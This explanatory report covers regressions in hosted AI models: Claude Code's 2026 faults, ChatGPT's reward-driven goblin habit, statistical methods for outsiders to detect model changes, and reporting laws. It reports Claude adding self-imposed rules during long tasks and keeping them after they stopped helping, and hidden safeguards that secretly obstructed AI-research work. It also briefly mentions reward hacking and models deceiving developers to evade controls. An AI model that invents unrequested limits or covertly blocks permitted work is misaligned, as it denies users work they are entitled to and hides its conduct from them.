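Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems". But the three changes probably do not explain all of the complaints. The first change took effect on 4 March, while an AMD engineer who audited her Claude Code sessions dated the decline to February. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, because it became the default for Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and Cherny had found signs that it was causing errors. The postmortem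 doesn't mention adaptive thinking. It also doesn't address a complaint InfoQ noticed on Reddit that Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model without making this obvious to the user.

### Which changes were deliberate?

Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose and told users, so nobody had to search for the cause. The release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting. The new default lasted 34 days because Anthropic thought most users would prefer it, and then tried to get the others to change the setting themselves before admitting that the new default was the wrong choice.

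The instruction to be brief was also deliberate, but its effect on coding was unintended. The instruction worked as written, so a review for programming errors would have found nothing wrong. The caching change was meant as a saving, but it contained a programming error. All three faults of 2025 were accidents, though two involved code designed to make the system faster.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was running short of computing power and had quietly made Claude worse to save some. The company denied this in 2025 and again in 2026. But it acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, and it had openly tightened usage limits for that reason, so the suspicion was not far-fetched.

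The bugs are little evidence that Anthropic degraded its models to save computing power. Misrouting requests or corrupting answers is not a sensible way to do that, and Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency when it switched to exact top-k. The evidence on the deliberate changes is less clear. Less reasoning makes answers faster and users' allowances last longer, but it also costs Anthropic less. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had pruned idle sessions to cut costs and was using "latency" as an excuse. According to the postmortem, that change was meant to speed up responses and lower users' costs. Any of these aims could have led to the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered most.

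Anthropic's denials became harder to trust in June 2026, when it did secretly restrict Claude, though for a different reason. After the launch of a new model, Fable 5, users found that Claude seemed to obstruct long language model research projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had added hidden safeguards to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models. These could alter an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June, two days after introducing them. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, later acknowledged that the company had been wrong not to tell users.

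Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He attributed other complaints to a habit the company had also seen in a later model, Opus 5.5, and in its own internal work. During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop helping. A user whose project has stalled can find it hard to tell this unintended habit from a hidden restriction. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguards with a system that tells users when it blocks or redirects a request. It had only a temporary remedy for the habit, which was to ask Claude to review its self-imposed rules and drop any it no longer needed.

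## Why did a small verbal habit in ChatGPT take months to trace?

In November 2025 OpenAI found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins far more often than before. The habit looked harmless, so the company left it alone until a later model made it worse. It did not trace the cause until March 2026 at the earliest, and by then it had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. The main source is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

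### A few goblins in November

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began counting verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* excerpts a Wall Street Journal report about Barron Roth, a product manager. ChatGPT described his faulty code as a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins.

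A 175% rise means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. BBC's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins* points out that such increases may still involve only a small share of answers. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards. Someone who read 20 answers a day would see a goblin mentioned about once every six months. No single user could notice that change, and an evaluation that checks whether answers are correct would not detect it either.

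OpenAI wrote that the numbers "did not look especially alarming" at the time, which was a fair judgment about harm. But in a product with hundreds of millions of users, use of a word doesn't nearly triple by chance, so the increase was also a sign that something in training had changed. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any search for the cause at that stage. The company also allows that the habit may have been older than GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year.

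### How OpenAI traced the habit to one personality

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often. According to Gizmodo, some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again, this time breaking down the mentions by personality, an optional ChatGPT setting that changes its tone. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

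The habit came partly from the system prompt for that personality, which called for "playful use of language" and an appreciation of how strange the world is. That might explain occasional mentions of goblins, but it doesn't easily explain why they became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the training that had taught its models to adopt personalities was behind the increase.

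To test this, the researchers used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. They looked at how each reward signal had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers containing neither word. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

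This finding is strong evidence of where the habit came from, but the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each one. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the signal may have rewarded the general style rather than the word. Rescoring the same answers with only the creature removed would separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such test. Either way, training would have made goblins more common. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the high scores to human reviewers, as does Mother Jones. OpenAI mentions only a reward signal, without saying whether people or another model supplied the scores.

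### Why the goblins spread to other personalities

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit had spread anyway, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses. In an invented example, training raises the rate from 10 to 30 mentions per thousand answers with the prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Both rates triple, and Nerdy answers still mention goblins a hundred times as often as the others.

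The habit can spread because all the personalities share one set of weights, so training on Nerdy answers can change every other answer too. The model can learn to mention goblins only when the prompt asks for a nerd, or to mention them in general, and the reward is the same either way.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines which of these outcomes occurs. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted the mentions under others. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit widely to other prompts, while training under some of the more distinctive prompts mostly confined it to the training prompt. They repeated this with three other behaviors and 15 training prompts, for a total of 120 trained models.

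The researchers measured narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. They also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state before any of this training. The further a prompt moved it, the more narrowly the behavior stayed with that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Earlier training could weaken this separation. When the researchers first taught a model to answer under a playful persona the same way it did by default, the narrowness of later goblin training fell from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points.

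By this measure, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins might be fairly narrow, because the rate remained so much higher in the Nerdy personality than in the others. OpenAI noticed the spread because it looked at proportional change. A habit can stay mostly within one distinctive personality and still spread enough for users of other personalities to notice. The comparison is loose, since the experiment used much smaller models and taught them about goblins through examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

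### How one model's answers trained the next

OpenAI thinks the habit also spread through its training data. The company reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made the word "goblin" more common in those answers, a model that learns from them will use it more often even before any reward applies.

If a model mentioned goblins in one answer per thousand and a reward tripled that rate, the next model, trained on those answers, would start at three per thousand. The same reward would then raise the rate to nine. If the company removed the reward but kept the old answers as examples, the following model would still start at nine. If it removed the goblin mentions from the examples but kept the reward, the rate would start climbing again. Real models don't copy their examples this exactly, but this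 is why OpenAI needed to make both changes.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were justified. The search doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from this data. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici complains that OpenAI gave neither absolute rates nor confidence intervals, and did not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the reused data. She adds that users who imitate the model may feed its style back into it.

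### Why OpenAI could not simply go back

In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the setting that produced most of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, but its weights had not changed.

OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes could help only models it had not started training, and GPT-5.5 was in training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI released that model in late April without a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

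A rollback like the one that ended GPT-4o's flattery works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. GPT-5.4 had the same habit in a milder form, so OpenAI would have had to return users to a model from before GPT-5.1 to remove it, losing about five months of unrelated improvements.

Employees had noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there telling the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The line became public when the company posted Codex's code on GitHub. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the line appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. OpenAI later published a command for running Codex without the line to "let the creatures run free", so it evidently expected the goblins to come back.

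OpenAI's account mentions this instruction only for Codex, and the habit was still measurable elsewhere. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) reports that Arena, a website that evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.5 using "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often, especially outside its high-thinking mode. When the founder of a software company posted a GPT-5.5 reply about a "little perf gremlin", an OpenAI engineer answered, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

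Anyone who tried only a few prompts could have missed the habit. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests in which simple one-message chats with several GPT models never produced a goblin. The tests all used high reasoning, the mode in which Arena had seen the smaller increase, so the two results are compatible. The post also collected guesses about the cause, including that OpenAI had trained the model heavily on programming problems and that engineers' talk of "cursed" behavior had grown into a wider habit. By OpenAI's account, the habit did come from reinforcement learning, but from a different part of it, and only someone who could see the reward scores could have checked.

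### Was the fix superficial?

Andy Berman, who runs the software company Runlayer, mocked OpenAI on X for using a system prompt about goblins to address a training fault, according to eWeek. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". Mother Jones compared the case with Grok's replies about "white genocide" and criticized OpenAI for seeking lighter regulation while it is still learning how its own models work.

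OpenAI's account partly answers the first two criticisms. The instruction was a stopgap for GPT-5.5, and the company had also removed the reward and filtered the data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also distinguishes the instruction, which it calls a workaround, from those other changes. The critics are therefore right about GPT-5.5 but overlook what OpenAI did for later models. The comparison with Grok is weaker, because xAI blamed a person who had changed a prompt without permission, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins.

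A better objection is that a filter for creature words catches only the words on its list. Bogdanovici expects that if a model can no longer mention goblins, another mark of personality will replace them. That could happen if OpenAI wrote a new reward for playfulness, since any such reward may favor some easy sign of it. Zhao and colleagues tried a more general approach, penalizing the model during training for drifting from a reference persona. In their reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking, in which a model scores well without properly doing the task, from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Whether this would work on a model of ChatGPT's size is unknown.

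It is also unclear whether OpenAI's repair worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It mentions a September note from OpenAI about clearer prose in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the note shows selected examples side by side, which can't establish how often a habit occurs.

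### What a harmless habit can show

The goblin mentions are good evidence that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behavior in others, and that the change can persist after the setting is gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins. OpenAI's explanation of how this happened relies on its own data, which outsiders can't inspect, but the experiments by Zhao and colleagues make it more believable that the habit spread from one prompt to others.

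The months of delay are harder to interpret. OpenAI had counted mentions of goblins in November and chosen not to pursue the matter, and many people found them funny. Sam Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) ends with a wish that the company would leave the quirk alone. A habit that hurt people would have drawn more attention, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within five days. But it had known about milder flattery in GPT-4o for some time before that update, so a company may not promptly address even a harmful habit while it is still faint.

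Goblins were also unusually easy to count. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI caught this habit because a text search can find a single noun, and that most side effects of a reward would be subtler, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. The post concludes, without offering data, that such side effects are probably much more common than the known cases suggest, but its point about detection is sound. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish verbal tics from sycophancy. Counting phrases is enough to find a tic, but finding sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

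Training a model's personality can have more serious side effects than overuse of a noun. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not suffer.

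## How can people outside the company tell that a hosted model has changed?

OpenAI traced the goblins using reward scores and training data that nobody outside the company could see. Outsiders usually have only the model's answers. These can show that a model has changed if someone saved answers from before the change and collects enough new ones to compare. It is much harder to show from answers alone that the model has become worse, or why.

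### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions across eight tasks. OpenAI offered developers both versions at the time, so the researchers could compare them directly. Scores changed substantially on most of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
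|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? | 84.0% to 51.1% correct | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? | 83.6% to 35.2% correct | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 21% to 5% answered | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey | 97.6% to 22.1% answered | Up 2 points |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% to 37.8% correct | Down almost 9 points |
| Easy programming problems | 52% to 10% ran as delivered | 22% to 2% |
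| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% to 82.4% correct | Down 0.8 points |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two points. The researchers also ran each GPT-3.5 version twice on the opinion survey to see how often its answers varied between runs. They differed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, so randomness could not account for the difference.

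Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected when many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite" would show the same drop without losing any ability.

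The revised study, the source of the table's figures, used 500 primes and 500 composites, and its results partly support the objection. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. But the March version could not have scored 84% by always giving the same answer. When asked to reason step by step, the March version usually did, whereas the June version skipped the reasoning and gave answers averaging four characters. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. So GPT-4 did get worse at this task with this prompt, probably because it had stopped following the instruction to reason.

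The programming result is a clearer case of changed behavior. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the automatic judge rejected. Once the researchers stripped out the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Software that ran the answers directly would still have broken, even though the model had become better at programming.

OpenAI has long since replaced these models, and the study's numbers don't describe current ones. Its method could also detect only changes that somebody had thought to test for. *ChatLog* (Tu et al., 2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers over several months and found that its scores changed in steps. One reading comprehension score, for instance, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, then changed little until the summer. Steps like these suggest separate updates, but the scores alone can't show what OpenAI updated.

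### How many trials does it take?

Large changes are easy to find by counting correct answers, but small ones need surprisingly many trials. For two versions with similar pass rates near *p*, the number of trials needed for each version to detect a difference of *d* is approximately

n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so comparing two identical versions gives a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. The formula assumes independent trials.

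With pass rates near 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25. Detecting a drop of 33 points, like GPT-4's on the prime test, then takes fewer than 40 trials per version. Detecting a 3-point drop takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 4,400. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number of trials somewhat, because neither version gets a harder set.

Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to find. Suppose Claude normally solves a task half the time but always fails when the request goes to the wrong server. At the start of Claude's routing fault, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, which would lower the average success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take 16 × 0.25 / 0.004², or 250,000 trials per version. At the fault's peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by 8 points and 625 trials per version would be enough, but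 the peak lasted only an hour.

A fault with an unmistakable symptom takes far fewer requests to detect, because the tester only has to see it once. If 0.8% of answers contained an obvious error, about 370 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This calculation fails under sticky routing, because all 370 requests from one account might reach a healthy server. A tester would need many accounts or many separate sessions to make the trials close to independent.

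### Comparing whole sets of answers

A pass rate reduces each answer to right or wrong and throws away everything else in the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the wording itself. Their test has four steps:

- Choose about 25 prompts and collect several random answers to each from a trusted source. This can be a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, or the same API at an earlier date.
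- Collect the same number from the API under test.
- For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Average these counts within each set and between the two sets.
- Check whether answers from different sets resemble each other less than answers from the same set do, by more than chance would produce.

The researchers call the resulting distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long, and two answers match at 20 positions on average when both come from the same set, old or new, but at 17 when one comes from each. The distance, before any scaling, is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To see whether 6 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the test reports a change.

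This test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level, using an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 in all. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory and money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected additional training more than half the time after 42 small training steps. It could detect training on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the tester doesn't have to guess which subject an update concerned.

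In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of the 31 by chance even if all of them ran the published weights, so most of the 11 differences were almost certainly real. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than a completely different model's would have.

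The test is good at finding differences but doesn't measure whether they matter. An update that makes every answer slightly shorter could trigger it without harming anyone. Running the test daily at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. Reducing that number would take a stricter threshold, which requires more answers to keep the same power.

### Tracking the probabilities behind the words

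Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each possible next token, usually as a logarithm. These probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If an update raises the probability of a word from 40% to 41%, a tester who sees only the chosen words needs about 38,000 answers from each version to detect the change, by the same formula, while one who sees the probabilities can read the logarithm's shift from −0.916 to −0.892 almost directly.

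The log probabilities an API returns vary a little even when the model stays the same, because of small differences in how the servers carry out the calculation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore average repeated readings for each token and test whether the averages have changed, requesting only one token of output each time. They report that this method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as existing methods, which makes it affordable to monitor many APIs continuously.

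The method works only if the provider returns probabilities. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, which is usually far too small for a user to notice, so an alarm is a reason to run other tests but is poor evidence of a regression. The method could also miss a fault in code that runs after the model has calculated the probabilities. If the API reports the correct probability for "Paris" and the sampling code then drops the word, the monitored number looks normal.

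### Checking for a substituted model

When a company sells access to a model whose weights are public, a customer may suspect it of serving a cheaper model under the same name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a way to check, using a reference copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. For each prompt, the auditor requests one answer from the API and generates many from the reference copy, typically 100. The auditor then scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, and finds where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so answers that keep landing near one end show that the models differ.

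Zhu and colleagues also consider a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. This makes the change harder to detect, as a routing fault does. If the provider substitutes the model for one request in ten, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and a comparison of averages needs a hundred times as many requests to detect it.

*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these tests by the access they require. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only answers, while the rank-based one also needs the reference model's internal scores. Both check whether the answers are statistically plausible for the model. A stricter check uses the same random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices during sampling, for the API and the reference model, so an auditor can compare their choices one by one. This check requires the provider's cooperation.

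Outsiders can't run the rank-based test on GPT, Claude or Gemini because they don't have the models' weights. They can instead compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, but only if they began saving answers before the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The paper criticizes this and other studies of changing models for not stating the smallest change they could have detected. Without that figure, a result of "no change" could mean that the model was stable or that the test was too weak to detect a change.

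All these methods also test an API, but many updates happen elsewhere. The three changes that degraded Claude Code in March and April 2026 never affected the API, so even a perfect API monitor would have missed them. The same model name can also refer to different versions in different products. When OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, Codex kept the July versions under the same names, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Tests of Sol in Codex that week therefore measured a different version from the one in ChatGPT.

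### An audit from a customer's own logs

Claude Code users can get much better evidence of a change than people using a chat window, because the tool works on their own files and they can log what it does. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, used such records in a complaint on the tool's public GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the complaint's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates".

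Laurenzo had analyzed 6,852 sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. She counted habits that an engineer would recognize as careless, rather than how often Claude solved a problem. Her team used a "stop hook", a script that runs when Claude tries to finish, to catch it giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that these violations went from zero in early March to about ten a day. The average number of times Claude read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which draws on an article in The Register. Claude also began rewriting whole files where it had previously made small edits.

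Changes this large can be detected without thousands of trials, and they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Ruling out other causes is harder, because one team's records can't separate a change in Claude from other changes over the same months, such as new projects or new ways of using the tool. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, which makes those explanations less likely. A count of zero would also mean little if the team had only just started using the hook.

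Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, three weeks later, supports the part of the audit that concerns March. The violations began on 8 March, four days after the company lowered the default reasoning effort, and a model that thinks less might well read less before it edits. The caching bug could have contributed only in the last week before Laurenzo filed her complaint, and the instruction to be brief came too late to affect her figures. The postmortem does not explain the February decline in her title. Her evidence showed that something had changed, but Anthropic's own records were needed to connect the March decline with particular changes.

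### When the company publishes the loss

Outsiders would have to investigate far less if companies reported what each update made worse. OpenAI did this for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. ChatGPT uses Luna for people on the free and Go plans, people who aren't signed in, and Plus and Pro subscribers who have used up their allowance of the main model. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that OpenAI promised in its release notes that answers would be more concise and less excessively flattering.

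On the same day, OpenAI published an addendum to Luna's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. The new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives the results on OpenAI's health tests, where higher scores are better:

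| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The average answer to the health questions became about 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Shorter answers leave out more, but the main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the decline. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version's mental health score. If the old score was equally uncertain, the 3-point drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

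Few outsiders could have found this on their own. Detecting a 2.2-point drop in a pass rate near 50% takes more than 8,000 trials per version, and the tester would also have needed to query the old version during the three weeks it was in use. OpenAI's disclosure was still incomplete. It showed factual error rates only in a chart, without exact figures in the text. Infobae also cites the website Mixed, which noticed that OpenAI's announcement included no comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased. Readers could therefore see that the update had lowered scores on several tests, but they couldn't judge whether it had reduced flattery as intended.

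A company can also revise figures it has already published. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its page first listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI cut the figure to 2% within hours and later restored it to 4.2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was lower than Sol's in both versions, but someone who had saved only one copy could have mistaken a correction to the page for a change in the model.

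### Would the law require a report?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed reporting deadline for these developers, but a voluntary code of practice does.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
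| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Severe safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |

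None of these laws requires a company to report a change in a model's behavior unless it causes one of the listed harms, so they wouldn't cover Luna's lower scores, Claude's coding faults or the goblins. The EU's definition of an incident is the broadest. Under it, OpenAI might have had to report serious harm to someone's health if GPT-4o's flattery had contributed to it, and Grok's pictures of undressed people could plausibly count as a breach of fundamental rights. California's list is too narrow to cover either case.

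California also requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. This comes closer to a duty to disclose updates, but the law doesn't define how much change is substantial. A developer could reasonably argue that an update that makes answers shorter and less flattering doesn't qualify.

A lawsuit can address conduct that these reporting rules don't cover. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable to keep people, including minors, on the service for as long as possible.

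## Taken together, how quickly were these failures noticed, diagnosed and reversed?

These failures lasted from less than a day to several months. The table lists fifteen faults in the order they began. Times in parentheses run from the start of the fault. "First mitigation" means the first step that helped even users who did nothing, so Anthropic's notices about changing the effort setting don't count.

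| Fault | Start | Company recognized it | First mitigation | End for all users | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies | 7 Feb 2023 | 15 Feb | 17 Feb (10 days) | Unknown | 15 Feb, in part |
| Gemini's images of people | Early Feb 2024 | 21 Feb | 22 Feb (3 weeks) | 22 Feb, by switching the feature off | 23 Feb |
| ChatGPT's gibberish | 20 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb | 21 Feb (about a day) | 21 Feb | Day unknown |
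| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 Apr 2025 | 27 Apr | 27 Apr (3 days) | 29 Apr (5 days) | 29 Apr; in full 2 May |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025 | Unknown | 14 May (hours) | 14 May (probably under 15 hours) | 15 May |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July (16 hours) | 8 July (16 hours) | 11–12 July |
| Claude's routing fault | 5 Aug 2025 | Late Aug | 4 Sept (30 days) | 16–18 Sept (42–44 days) | 17 Sept |
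| Claude's stray characters | 25 Aug 2025 | Probably by 28 Aug | 28 Aug (3 days) | 2 Sept (8 days) | 17 Sept |
| Claude's compiler bug | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | By 4 Sept | 4 Sept (9–10 days) | Unknown; 12 Sept at the earliest | 17 Sept |
| Codex's lost settings | 1 Oct 2025 | By 9 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan (100 days) | Unknown | 8 Jan, by an outsider |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Nov 2025 or earlier | Nov 2025 | Mid-March 2026 (4 months) | Unknown | 29 Apr 2026 |
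| Grok's undressed pictures | Late Dec 2025 | Unclear | 8 Jan 2026 (2 weeks) | Unknown | None |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Unknown | 7 Apr (34 days) | 7 Apr, perhaps later for some | 23 Apr |
| Claude Code's caching bug | 26 Mar 2026 | Unknown | 10 Apr (15 days) | 10 Apr (15 days) | 23 Apr |
| Claude Code's brevity instruction | 16 Apr 2026 | By 20 Apr | 20 Apr (4 days) | 20 Apr (4 days) | 23 Apr |

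For Bing Chat and Gemini, the start date is the launch date, though people needed time to find the faults. The last column gives only the latest possible diagnosis date, because companies seldom say when they found a cause. Anthropic identified the bug behind Claude's stray characters on 2 September 2025 and published its account 15 days later.

Eight of the fifteen faults ran for ten days or more before the first mitigation, and five have no known end date.

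### Where the time went

Companies usually spent longer noticing a fault and deciding to act than carrying out the fix. Anthropic could have restored Claude Code's old effort setting at any time, but took 34 days to decide to do so. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt three days after the rollout began and finished the rollback two days later. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations two days after acknowledging a problem, and Google paused Gemini's images of people one day after acknowledging one.

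Anthropic took unusually long to fix Claude's routing fault after finding it. Getting the corrected routing onto every platform took another 12 to 14 days, which was still less than a third of the fault's total duration.

Lifting a restriction could take far longer than imposing it. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and its *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return 188 days later.

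The first public explanation was often incomplete. On 9 July 2025 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget. About three days later, xAI gave a fuller account, blaming old instructions that a code change had brought back. Anthropic's early accounts of the 2025 and 2026 faults each left out a bug.

### What went with speed

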